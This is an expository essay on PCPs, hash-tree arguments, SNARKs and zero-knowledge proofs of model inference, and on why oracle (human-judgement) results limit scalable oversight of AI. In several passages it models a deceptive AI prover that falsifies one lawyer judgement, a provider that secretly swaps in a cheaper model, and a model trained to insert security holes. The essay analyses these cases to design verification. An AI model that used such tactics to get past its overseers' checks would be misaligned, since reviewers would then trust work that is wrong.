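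Irit Dinur used this view in 2005 to prove the PCP theorem without polynomials. She starts with a graph whose points are variables and whose edges are conditions on pairs of variables. For a false claim, the prover may be able to satisfy all but one of a million conditions. Each round of her construction roughly doubles the fraction of conditions that the prover has to break, while the number of conditions grows by a constant factor. After about 20 rounds, the fraction rises from one in a million to a constant.

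A round works as follows:

- Dinur rewires the graph into an expander, a graph with few edges in which every small group of points has many edges leading out of it.
- At every point, the prover now gives values for all the variables within t steps, instead of for one variable. A new condition takes a random walk of about t steps and compares the values given at its two ends, both with each other and with the old conditions they cover.
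- The prover's answers have become longer, so Dinur replaces each new condition with a small inner PCP that brings them back to their original size. The inner claims have constant size, so the Hadamard proof is good enough.

Before the change, the verifier noticed a broken condition only when it picked the edge with that condition. Now any walk that crosses the edge can reveal it, and walks of t steps cross it about t times as often. The prover could give the same variable different values at different points, but then many walks would reveal the disagreement. The inner PCPs undo part of the gain, so t has to be large enough to make up for the loss.

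### How short can the document be?

Each round lengthens the list by a constant factor, so the final list is polynomial in the length of the original. Dinur obtained a much shorter document by starting from a PCP by Ben-Sasson and Sudan, in which every document for a false claim already broke a fraction of the conditions equal to one over a power of log N. She then needed only about log log N rounds, and the document's length was N times a power of log N, compared with N^(1+ε) in 1991.

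In Dinur's version the verifier could read just two symbols (entries of constant size, longer than a bit), but its error, the probability of accepting a false claim, was close to 1. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, kept the two symbols and the near-linear length and made the error ε as small a constant as desired. They used high-dimensional expanders, which extend expanders from edges to triangles and larger groups of points. The length is N(log N)^C, where C, with the bounds known at the time, was doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε. In November 2026 Dikstein, Oppenheim and Valentiner-Branth, in *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs*, removed one of the two exponentials. They acknowledge that another 2026 construction, by Dikstein, Dinur, Hopkins and Singer, does better. Its power of log N doesn't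 depend on ε, and its error can shrink as N grows.

Others have looked for simpler ingredients. O'Donnell and Singer (2025), in *Low-soundness direct-product testers and PCPs from Kaufman–Oppenheim complexes*, use high-dimensional expanders that are more elementary to describe. Hopkins and Ray (2026), in *A Simple Sub-Polynomial Degree Coboundary Expander*, derive a simple PCP of near-linear length from chains of subspaces. *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (2026) instead uses computations that survive deliberate damage. The resulting proof has length N^(1+ε), and one check exposes a false claim with probability of only one over a power of log N.

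"Near-linear" describes how the proof's length grows when N is very large. If the power of log N were ten, the factor for a computation of a million steps would be about 20^10, or ten trillion.

### A small reliable machine and a herd of supercomputers

In the PCP theorem the verifier still reads the whole statement, which takes time proportional to n. Babai and colleagues had already found a way around this in 1991. They describe a market in which a Solver sells the results of long computations, an Editor rewrites the Solver's record, and a Checker examines the rewritten record. Suppose the program, input, output, record and running time are all at most t in size. For any ε above zero:

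- The Editor takes time t^(1+ε).
- The Checker takes time (log t)^O(1/ε), a power of log t that grows as ε shrinks.
- If the record is correct, the Checker always accepts.
- If the Checker accepts for more than 1% of its possible coin flips, then the program, input and output it received are within 1% of valid codewords, and a correct record exists for the originals they encode.

A smaller ε reduces the Editor's time but increases the Checker's. Suppose the Checker's time were log t raised to exactly 2/ε, and the computation took a trillion steps, so that log t is about 40. With ε = 1/2, the document has up to 10^18 places and the Checker takes 40^4, or about 2.6 million, steps. With ε = 1/4, the document has only up to 10^15 places, but the Checker takes 40^8, or about 6.6 trillion, steps, which is more than the computation itself.

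All this depends on the program, input and output arriving in an error-correcting code, so that the Checker can tell from a few random reads which input the proof concerns. Someone the user trusts has to do or confirm the encoding, which takes time nearly proportional to n. This requirement would hardly matter for short theorems with long proofs, because the Checker could read the whole statement. Babai and colleagues expected such cases to be rare, because a self-contained theorem in topology would have to include the definitions and axioms from several textbooks, and computer programs often have long inputs and outputs.

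Only the Checker has to be reliable. It is tiny and works for every problem, so engineers could build it into hardware and test it thoroughly once. Babai and colleagues imagine one dependable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" that run powerful but unreliable software on untested hardware. If reliability is expensive, this could save a lot, since the unreliable machines only have to do somewhat more computation.

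A last layer of encoding protects the document against accidental damage. If fewer than 10% of its places are corrupted, the Checker still accepts with high probability and can recover any single place in time polynomial in log t. This tolerance does not extend to mistakes in the underlying proof, because even one wrong bit there makes the encoded document differ from every correct one in more than 10% of its places.

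The Solver doesn't have to store the whole document either. It can supply a program that computes the contents of any place the Checker asks for, but the program could adapt its answers to earlier questions. Babai and colleagues propose running a second copy separately, asking it one of those questions at random, and rejecting if the answers differ. After enough repetitions, this catches a program that adapts, as long as the copies can't communicate.

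The Checker confirms that the Solver followed the user's specification, which may be stricter than the user needs. Suppose a user wants to know whether a large number is composite and specifies that the Solver must find a divisor. The Solver then has to factor the number, although much faster methods can show whether it is composite without finding a divisor.

### PCPs of proximity: when nobody has encoded the input

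If the input comes in plain form and the verifier can't read all of it, the guarantee has to weaken as it does in property testing. Two groups, Ben-Sasson, Goldreich, Harsha, Sudan and Vadhan in one and Dinur and Reingold in the other, developed PCPs of proximity for this case. The verifier may read a few places of the input and a few places of a document, and it has to meet these conditions:

- If the input has the property, some document makes the verifier always accept.
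- If the input is ε-far from having the property, the verifier rejects with at least a constant probability, whatever the document contains.

For every property that a computer can decide in polynomial time, the number of places the verifier reads depends only on ε. To check that the n values in the table lie on one polynomial of degree n/2, the verifier reads a constant number of values, compared with about √n when it has an interactive prover. The written proofs of Gur and Rothblum hardly help with some properties. They are much weaker than the proofs here because their verifier reads the whole document. Here the verifier reads only a few places, so the document can be longer than the input.

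The encoded inputs of 1991 fit the same definition. The codeword of a false input is far from the codeword of every true one, so even a verifier that rejects only inputs far from correct will reject it.

Composition also needs PCPs of proximity. An ordinary inner PCP would show only that some entries could pass the outer verifier's test, not that the entries actually in the document do. With a PCP of proximity, the inner verifier treats those entries as its input and reads them in a few places. The designer therefore has to arrange the outer proof so that entries that fail the test are usually far from any that would pass.

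### What a PCP demands

The prover has to fix the document before the verifier draws its questions. In the Hadamard proof, a prover who saw the 12 questions first could make up 12 bits that pass all the tests, whether or not the equations have a solution. The verifier can prevent this by holding the document, having someone trustworthy store it, questioning two provers who cannot communicate, or making the prover commit to the document with cryptographic hashing.

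Nobody could learn from a PCP why its claim is true. For a system with 1,000 variables, a typical bit in the long Hadamard table is the sum of about half a million products. A rejection is almost as uninformative. When a line in an ordinary write-up fails a check, the reader knows where to look for the mistake. In a PCP, the encoding spreads the mistake over most of the document. A failed test shows only that a few bits conflict, so anyone repairing the work has to go back to the original.

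The prover also has to do more than the original work. With ε = 0.1, a record of a trillion steps grows about sixteenfold, ignoring constant factors. For a mathematical argument, the larger task would be writing the whole proof in a formal language, which someone has to do before the Editor can start. A gap that experts would fill in without thinking breaks a rule in the table just as a real error does.

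Finally, acceptance shows only that some valid proof exists. Babai and colleagues point out that the Checker may accept a document that contains errors, although a procedure can then correct them place by place. Acceptance also doesn't show that an argument the prover has published elsewhere is correct, just as a valid Lean proof need not match the paper it accompanies. This hardly matters for an ordinary computation, because a fixed program run on a fixed input has only one correct record.

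## Cryptographic arguments, and proofs that a given model was run

A PCP is reliable only if the prover fixes the document before it sees the verifier's questions. Sending the whole document to the verifier would fix it, but Micali (2000) points out in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that this saves nothing. The verifier has to receive every bit and keep track of the order, and the document is longer than the certificate it replaces. Using cryptography, the prover can instead keep the document and send a short fingerprint that commits the prover to the contents of every position.

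### A hash tree with eight leaves

The fingerprint comes from a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. There are more texts than short strings, so some texts must share one. Two such texts form a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision in a practical amount of time.

In the late 1970s Ralph Merkle arranged hashes in a tree. For a document with eight places, p1 to p8, the prover builds it from the bottom up:

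- It hashes each place, which gives eight strings from h1 = H(p1) to h8 = H(p8).
- It hashes neighbouring pairs of strings, which gives h12 = H(h1, h2), h34, h56 and h78.
- It hashes pairs again, which gives h1234 and h5678.
- It hashes these two into a single string, the root.

The prover computes fifteen hashes and sends only the root. When the verifier later asks about place 3, the prover sends p3, h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes p3 to get h3, then combines h3 with h4 to get h34, h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root, the verifier accepts p3 as the content of place 3.

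Suppose the prover could pass this check with two different values for place 3. In both cases the last step hashes a pair of strings to the same root. If the two pairs differ, they are a collision. Otherwise both cases have the same h1234, and the same reasoning applies one level down. If no higher level produces a collision, two different values of p3 must have the same hash, which is a collision. A prover who can't find collisions can therefore pass the check with only one value for each place.

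Doubling the document's length adds one string to each answer. For a document with 10^15 places, an answer contains about 50 strings, or 1,600 bytes.

### Kilian's four messages

In 1992 Joe Kilian used a hash tree to hold a prover to a PCP that the verifier never receives. The protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends its description. (Every fixed function has collisions, and a prover might already have one stored.)
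2. The prover writes out the PCP, builds the hash tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier flips its coins and sends the places it wants to read.
4. The prover sends the contents of those places, each with its strings from the tree.

The verifier checks every answer against the root and then runs the ordinary PCP test on the contents.

The proof that this is sound is a thought experiment in which we return the prover to the moment after message 2 and ask it many different sets of questions. If two answers about the same place disagree, they contain a hash collision. Otherwise, all the answers come from one fixed document, and a false claim passes only as often as the PCP allows. A verifier who controls the prover's machine can actually return it to that moment, and then doesn't need the hash tree.

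If the document has 10^15 places and the verifier reads 60 of them, it receives about 96 kilobytes and computes about 3,000 hashes, besides reading the claim. The prover still has to compute and hash all 10^15 places.

### Micali's certificate

The verifier in Kilian's protocol only sends random choices, so Micali let the prover generate them. The prover hashes the root, uses the result as the verifier's random choices, and publishes the root with the answers to the resulting questions. Anyone can check what the prover published later, without talking to the prover. If the prover changes one place in the document, the root changes, and so do the questions.

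A dishonest prover can now keep trying in private. It changes one place, recomputes the 50 or so hashes above it, and looks at the new questions, repeating this until it gets a set it can answer. If a false claim passes one time in a million, this takes about a million tries, which an ordinary computer might finish in a few minutes. The designer therefore has to make the error far smaller. With three-bit tests that let a false claim through half the time, using 128 repetitions instead of 20 would reduce the error to 2^−128 and increase the certificate from about 96 to 600 kilobytes. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, this is why the default target for Flock, a proof system from 2026, is 128 bits of security, whereas 40 bits are enough when a verifier watches each attempt.

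Micali proved that his certificates are sound if the hash function is a random oracle, a function that assigns every input a random output and that all parties can query. Real hash functions are short programs, so using one requires a further conjecture, which may be false. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a non-interactive version of the layered protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues. For any hash function, they could design a circuit for which a prover can pass verification with a false output. The attack requires a specially built circuit, so users who choose their own circuits are much less exposed than users who accept circuits from strangers.

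### What the verifier gains and loses

Micali's method provides a short certificate for every computation, including those that lack the structure an ordinary short certificate requires. For a computation of T steps, the prover's time is polynomial in T, and the verifier's time grows as a power of log T, apart from the time to read the claim. Unlike the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the method doesn't require the circuit to be shallow.

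In return, the verifier gives up soundness against an all-powerful prover. Many documents with 10^15 places share the same 256-bit root, so a prover with unlimited computing power could find one to match any set of questions. Acceptable certificates for false claims usually exist, but the verifier relies on nobody being able to find one. Theorists call a proof with this weaker guarantee an argument.

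For a good 256-bit hash function, the best general method of finding a collision takes about 2^128 steps. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need around ten trillion years. But a new attack could suddenly make collisions much easier to find. A verifier who had already completed Kilian's interactive protocol could still trust the result, but a stored certificate would count as evidence only if someone could show that it was older than the attack.

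### SNARKs

Modern descendants of Micali's certificates are called SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check. "Of knowledge" means that a prover who succeeds must have the evidence behind the claim, such as a solution to a set of equations, since an efficient procedure could extract it from the prover. An argument without this last requirement is called a SNARG. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. So far, SNARKs have been used mainly in blockchains.

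SNARKs differ in the cryptography that stops the prover from changing its answers. Some use only hash trees, and their proofs are often hundreds of kilobytes long. Others use elliptic curves, and the smallest of these proofs are about 200 bytes long. The SNARKs with the smallest proofs need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and then destroys them, because anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs. A third group relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain short vectors are hard to find.

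### Assumptions that AI-discovered results have put in question

The choice of cryptography matters more now that AI systems have begun to find new algorithms. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi, gives this as a reason to avoid cryptography when overseeing AI. It cites claims, still under review, about the Exponential Time Hypothesis and elliptic curves.

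Anthropic announced its own disproof of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, the same day as OpenAI. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions on true-or-false variables when each condition involves at most three of them. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms solve it for n variables in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

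The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. For a million variables, though, log log n / √log n is still about 0.97, before any constant factor. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated when Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older ones. Even with his improvements, the crossover comes at about 2^420 conditions when there are as many conditions as variables. That is more than the number of particles in the visible universe. Claude models drafted his preprint and searched for its proofs, but he reports that another researcher's separate calculation matches his figures for the original algorithm.

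The claims look fairly solid. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Anthropic published a Lean version too. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's result confirms a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false and propose going back to a weaker one from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) more cautiously describes the preprints as claims. The review that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are helping to organise had not produced a verdict by early December.

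Even if the review confirms the result, it does little direct damage to cryptography, because the hypothesis is about the hardest instances of 3-SAT, while cryptography needs problems that are hard on randomly chosen instances.

Elliptic curves are a more serious concern. Their security depends on the discrete logarithm problem, in which an attacker is given a starting point on the curve and the result of adding it to itself x times, and has to find x. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) explains that the finite-field version of this problem has long had subexponential algorithms, but that nobody knew a comparable method for elliptic curves in general. On 28 October, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and six co-authors released a preprint that gives one, assuming the new results about 3-SAT are correct. According to 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, a 24 November preprint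 gives a deterministic subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms.

Nobody has reported breaking an elliptic curve of the size used in practice. If the October algorithm, like the 3-SAT algorithms, beats existing methods only on enormous inputs, it is no practical threat. But it still removes a reason to trust elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break anyway.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model, including a quantum attack on the lattice mathematics behind two American encryption standards. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that 21 independent cryptographers found the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. At the sizes in use, it would take much more computing power than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. The weakness is in structured lattices, which are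 faster to work with. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, according to Kiến Thức's *Claude phát hiện điểm yếu trong mã hóa hậu lượng tử*. A lattice-based SNARK with the same kind of structure now deserves less long-term confidence.

None of these results affects collision-resistant hashing. Someone could try to find a collision by writing two copies of the hash function as a 3-SAT problem, but this would take tens of thousands of variables. With 50,000 variables, an algorithm that reduced the exponent to 1% of n would still take 2^500 steps, far more than the 2^128 of the general method. UA.News' *Anthropic reports theoretical weaknesses in US crypto standards* reports that Ben Madi, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, said there is no public evidence of AI and quantum computers speeding up brute-force attacks on SHA-256, a standard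 hash function, but his remark doesn't cover cleverer attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* reports that in July, Anthropic announced that a model had found an attack on a simplified version of AES, a common cipher that is closer in design to hash functions than lattices are.

Hash trees are therefore the safest foundation for arguments at present. But nobody has proved that any hash function is collision-resistant, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP. Researchers found collisions in two earlier standard hash functions, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017.

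### Proving that a model produced an answer

Suppose a hospital pays for answers from a large AI model, and the provider could save money by secretly using a smaller one. The provider can publish a commitment to the large model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and attach a SNARK to each answer. The hospital can then confirm that the answer came from the committed weights without seeing them.

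Most of the work in running such a model is matrix multiplication, which suits the sum-check protocol. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the schoolbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The value of the product's extension at one random point is a sum of 4,096 terms, so the parties can check a claim about it in 12 rounds, with three numbers per round. The prover still has to compute the product, but the extra work grows only with the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix. Other steps, such as exponentials, are hard to express as polynomials, so the prover usually shows that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table.

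Three published systems give an idea of the cost:

- In 2021 Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang reported that zkCNN took 88 seconds to prove one answer from an image classifier with 15 million weights. The proof was 341 kilobytes long, and checking it took about 0.06 seconds.
- In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that zkLLM could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes.
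- In 2025 the developers of zkGPT reported a proving time of under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019.

A model with 13 billion weights performs about 50 trillion operations to process 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), which a data-centre chip can do in about a second. By this rough estimate, proving the run takes several hundred to a thousand times as long as the run itself. Newer systems may do better, but the overhead is large even for simpler tasks. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reports that Flock took 19.8 seconds on one processor core to prove about a million steps of a hash function, or about 53,000 steps a second. Without the proof, an ordinary core computes millions of these steps a second.

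A provider could afford this for an occasional important answer but hardly for every conversation. It could also commit to all its answers and prove a random sample. That would catch a provider that often substitutes a cheaper model, but would probably miss a single substitution.

### What such a proof establishes

The proof shows that these weights, on this input, gave this output, but not that the output is correct or safe. If the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the proof confirms only that the model gave that answer. If someone trained the model to insert security holes into code, an insecure program will still come with a valid proof. The proof covers the arithmetic in the circuit, which rounds numbers differently from the software that normally runs the model, so a few answers may differ.

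The commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show they are any good. For that, the hospital has to know that someone evaluated the model with this commitment. The input may also include instructions from the provider that the hospital never sees, unless the proof has to reveal them.

A SNARK can establish more if someone writes the desired property as a program. The prover can then show that the model's code passes a fixed set of tests, or that a committed model correctly answers at least 80% of the questions in a fixed test, according to a given answer key. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* lists two such systems. ZkAudit proves the results of audits on private models and training data, and OATH certifies that a model's decisions are fair while keeping the model and its users' data private. Each guarantee covers only what the program checks, so OATH can certify fairness only as its formula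 defines it.

Nobody can write a lawyer's approval of a contract as such a program. The prover could substitute a second AI model that imitates the lawyer and prove that this model output an approval. The proof would establish only what the model output, and someone would still have to find out how often its outputs match the lawyer's decisions.

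## Why human judgement breaks the strongest results

The sum-check protocol, PCPs and SNARKs all start from a written-out circuit. They stop working once a computation includes questions to an oracle, such as a lawyer asked to judge a clause. Theorists have proved that, for many computations with such questions, no other method with a single untrusted prover can replace these three.

### What relativisation means

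A theorem relativises if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation can all query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. A superscript names the oracle, so IP^O is the class of questions that have interactive proofs when all three can query O.

Most proofs in complexity theory relativise, meaning that they still work if some of a program's steps are questions to an oracle. They do so because they run, repeat or interrupt the program without examining how it works. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* reviews hundreds of results from nearly two decades and names some results on interactive proofs as the exceptions. Ordinary certificates relativise. If a contract is bad because of clause 412, the prover names the clause and the verifier asks the lawyer, who is the oracle here, about it.

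Arithmetisation, the rewriting of logic as polynomials, does not work on human judgement. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe a clause: whether it caps liability, whether it renews automatically and whether it allows early exit. The prover claims that a lawyer would approve five of the eight combinations. The parties can start the sum-check protocol modulo 101. After three rounds, with the random numbers 5, 10 and 3, the verifier needs the value of the lawyer's judgement at the point (5, 10, 3). The lawyer can judge a clause with a cap (1) or without one (0), but no clause corresponds to the value 5.

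A suitable value does exist mathematically. It is a weighted sum of the lawyer's eight answers, given by their low-degree extension at (5, 10, 3). For example, the answer for a clause with a cap, no renewal and an early exit has weight 5 × (1 − 10) × 3 = −135, or 67 modulo 101. None of the eight weights is zero, so the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about all eight combinations, which is the work the protocol was meant to save. With thirty features, that would take more than a billion questions. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier would have nothing to check it against. The lawyer can't make up a number either, because an honest prover would then fail unless the number happened to equal the weighted sum.

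### From one awkward oracle to almost all oracles

The example shows only that one technique fails. Other techniques might still work, but a series of theorems rules out more and more of them.

In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, Sipser and Fortnow (1988) constructed an oracle for which some claims in coNP have no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle, but the discoveries of December 1989 proved them wrong. This surprised theorists, who had long taken conflicting oracle results as a sign that a problem was beyond current mathematics. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues later considered whether that principle still held.

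*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that the oracle of 1988 was typical. A random oracle, whose yes-or-no answers are coin flips, makes IP and PSPACE different with probability 1. The paper's example is the claim that the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the questions of length n. A computer with little memory can decide this by going through all 2^n questions, but no efficient verifier can confirm it, even with the help of an all-powerful prover. The paper also proved that some claims in coNP no longer have interactive proofs with such an oracle.

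These oracle results were poor predictors of what holds for ordinary computation. Fortnow warns against using results about a random oracle to draw conclusions about computation without one. But people who use human judgement to review AI work do have an oracle, so how far the results apply to them depends on how closely that oracle resembles the ones in the theorems.

PCPs fail because the verifier reads too little of the proof to find out what the human should judge. Suppose the claim is that an archive contains a document the lawyer would object to, and each document has a 1,000-bit catalogue number. That document's number is a short certificate, but the verifier reads only 60 bits of a proof. For any given coin flips, those bits can take at most 2^60 values, so they can direct the verifier to only a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 documents. Fortnow used this idea to construct oracles for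 which the PCP theorem fails even if the verifier may read n^k bits of the proof, for any fixed k.

*On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) extended the impossibility to several natural kinds of oracle. For a computation of t steps that queries a random oracle, no PCP lets the verifier's running time grow more slowly than t. For claims with a certificate of length t, the number of proof locations the verifier reads can't grow more slowly than t either.

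Short arguments can exist where useful PCPs don't, as they do for oracles that are random low-degree polynomials. The failure of PCPs therefore didn't prove that SNARKs with random oracles fail too, though many cryptographers expected them to because they are built on PCPs or similar proofs. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) gave the separate proof needed for the random oracle model (ROM). It shows that for some computations of t steps, the number of times the verifier must query the oracle grows as fast as t. This holds even if the prover's messages are long, the conversation has many rounds, and soundness is required only against provers with limited computing power. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites this result as the most direct limit on short arguments about computations that use an oracle.

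### The contract with 1,000 clauses

We can test the core of the proof with an example. An AI model drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses, and the contract is good only if a lawyer would approve every clause. A verifier may ask the model any number of questions, but it may ask the lawyer about only 50 clauses.

Suppose the lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses, the model defends the contract honestly, and the verifier accepts. Now suppose the lawyer would reject only clause 412. A dishonest model can send exactly the messages an honest model would send in the first case, so the verifier sees the same conversation unless it asks the lawyer about clause 412.

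The verifier may choose its 50 clauses at random or in response to the model's messages. Either way, when the contract is good, the average clause has a 5% chance of being checked, so at least one clause has a chance of 5% or less. If that clause is the bad one, the verifier accepts the contract with probability at least 95%.

In general, a verifier that always accepts good contracts and asks about q of m clauses will accept some bad contract with probability at least

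1 − q/m.

To reduce the chance of accepting a bad contract to one third, the verifier has to ask about at least 667 of the 1,000 clauses. Even if it may also reject a good contract a third of the time, it has to ask about at least 334. The section on property testing gave a similar bound for a verifier working alone. The new result is that an untrusted prover can't lower the bound.

A reader can't defeat the dishonest model by demanding reasons for each clause, adding rounds of questions, or making the model commit to its work in a hash tree. The model follows the honest procedure throughout and changes only one of the lawyer's answers, so its reasons and its hash tree are consistent with the false answer. The theorem also covers arguments that are sound only against provers with limited computing power, because the dishonest model doesn't need to break any cryptography and does hardly any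 more work than an honest one.

Barbara and colleagues had to change the example, because a random oracle would approve all 1,000 clauses with probability 2^−1000. A verifier that rejected every contract without reading it would almost always be right. They instead ask whether the number of approvals is odd or even, as Chang and colleagues had done. Changing any one answer then reverses whether the claim is true, so they can pair each oracle with another that differs only in that answer. A verifier that rarely asks about that answer must be wrong for one oracle in the pair.

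They also proved a limit on the length of the prover's messages. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and 1,000 optional choices, which give 2^1000 possible drafts, and the lawyer judges the clauses of each draft afresh. The prover claims that the lawyer would approve at least one draft in full. If the lawyer's answers were coin flips, this claim would have about a 63% chance of being true. The 1,000 choices that define such a draft are a certificate, and no argument can be much shorter. A message of 100 bits has only 2^100 possible forms, which is too few to identify the right draft among 2^1000, even if the verifier can ask the lawyer many questions.

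The argument about clause 412 works only if a single answer can change the outcome. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* avoids the impossibility theorems by considering only robust computations, whose results stay the same when a small share of the answers change. The argument also depends on which side the prover must defend. If the claim is that the contract is bad, one question about clause 412 is enough to confirm it.

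### What one prover can still do

The difficulty lies entirely in the lawyer's answers. The prover can list all the answers it claims to have received and use an ordinary SNARK to show that the rest of the work follows from them. But a false answer in the list is still as hard to find as a single wrong line in the million-line write-up.

Fortnow reached a similar conclusion about why the results on interactive proofs fail to relativise. Other researchers had blamed local checkability, a verifier's ability to check a computation one small patch at a time. He showed that this feature survives if the verifier can point the oracle to a passage in the proof instead of copying it out. A verifier can still check a single line that records a lawyer's answer, but the algebra that makes one bad line affect many places is missing.

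Chang and colleagues described a protocol that works with every oracle but, without the algebra, gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose a computation takes about a million steps. The prover states the contents of the computer's memory halfway through, which splits the claim into two halves. The verifier flips a coin to choose a half, and they repeat this until one step remains. The verifier then checks that step, querying the oracle if necessary. If the original claim is false, at least one half is false each time, so after 20 coin flips the verifier reaches a false step with a probability of at least about one in a million.

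This protocol covers all of PSPACE, for any oracle, but it is only slightly less likely to accept a false claim than a true one. It is no better than checking a random line. It would work far better if someone who knew which half was false picked the half to check, instead of leaving it to a coin flip, and debate is based on this idea.

### A rule of thumb for AI safety

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have used these results to propose a heuristic that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They reason that the verifier in AI safety settings is a person, whose judgement can't be extended to the points of a finite field.

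The researchers stress that the rule has limits. Nobody has defined exactly what makes a result non-relativising, and someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule. They would welcome that, because techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule also doesn't apply where a stronger verifier exists, such as the fixed programs that check the answers of self-proving models. Similarly, a program can check the dates, sums and cross-references that make up much of a contract review, so the rule hardly applies to that work.

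Relativising is also not enough to make a method useful. An oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the AI system's intuition. The system may reach a conclusion by intuition without being able to find the flaw in an argument against it. Modelling this requires a second oracle to represent the system's judgement.

### More provers

A verifier can gain power by questioning more than one prover. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. The verifier is like a detective who questions two suspects in separate rooms.

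Suppose a short program specifies which pairs of 2^1000 guests have quarrelled, and two provers claim that everyone can be seated at three tables without putting any such pair together. The seating plan is far too long to write down. The verifier picks two guests who have quarrelled with each other and asks one prover where the first sits and the other prover where the second sits. Sometimes it asks both provers about the same guest, to check that their plans match. A single prover could invent each answer to suit the earlier ones, but two provers who cannot communicate have to keep to a plan fixed in advance, much like the fixed document of a PCP.

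These checks alone would miss a plan that seats only one quarrelling pair together. Babai, Fortnow and Lund overcame this with arithmetisation and proved that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of questions that have proofs with several separated provers. NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length, such as the seating plan. The step that exposes a single bad pair needs algebra, unlike the consistency checks, so the result fails to relativise. Chang and colleagues extended their theorem to show that, with a random oracle, MIP and NEXP differ with probability 1.

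Fortnow suspects that the usual model treats these verifiers unfairly, because the seating plan could mention questions of exponential length, which an ordinary verifier has no time to ask the oracle. Even if the verifier could ask them, there would still be an oracle for which some claims in coNP have no proof with several provers.

The institute's researchers compare what a polynomial-time verifier needs with and without an oracle:

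| Claims the verifier can check | Provers needed without an oracle | Provers needed with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One, possibly dishonest | Two that compete |
| NEXP | Two that may collude but can't communicate | Two that compete, each able to question the other as an oracle |
| RE | Two that may collude and share entangled quantum bits | Two that compete and can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

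RE is the class of questions whose "yes" answers a program can confirm given enough time. It includes the question of whether a given program ever halts. The quantum result, by Ji and colleagues in 2020, is only of theoretical interest, because no real prover can do unlimited work.

In the NEXP row, the questioned prover must answer each question without seeing the earlier ones, which again fixes its answers in advance. The rival then searches for the one bad pair, so the verifier doesn't need algebra to expose it.

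In the last column, an assumption about the provers' motives replaces the algebra. The guarantee for two competing provers disappears if they collude, whereas the guarantee for two separated provers holds even if both want to deceive the verifier. The table shows which claims a verifier can check but leaves out how much work the provers must do, which is exponential in many of these protocols.

### Are human judgements like random bits?

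Someone who has seen a lawyer approve twenty confidentiality clauses can make a good guess about the next one, because the lawyer's answers aren't random. The theorems of Chang and of Barbara and their colleagues concern random oracles, so they don't automatically apply to people.

In slides about their paper, Barbara and colleagues rank oracles by how easy they are to predict. The easiest are simple enough to learn, so the parties can work out a program for the oracle's answers and then use ordinary proofs. The hardest are random oracles, for which short arguments are impossible. Low-degree polynomials lie in between. Barbara and colleagues leave open exactly which property of an oracle makes short arguments impossible.

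The contract argument, however, works without randomness. It requires only that the lawyer could reject any one clause while approving all the others. If the 1,000 clauses use just 40 standard wordings, and the lawyer always treats the same wording the same way, this is no longer possible, and 40 questions are enough to cover every clause.

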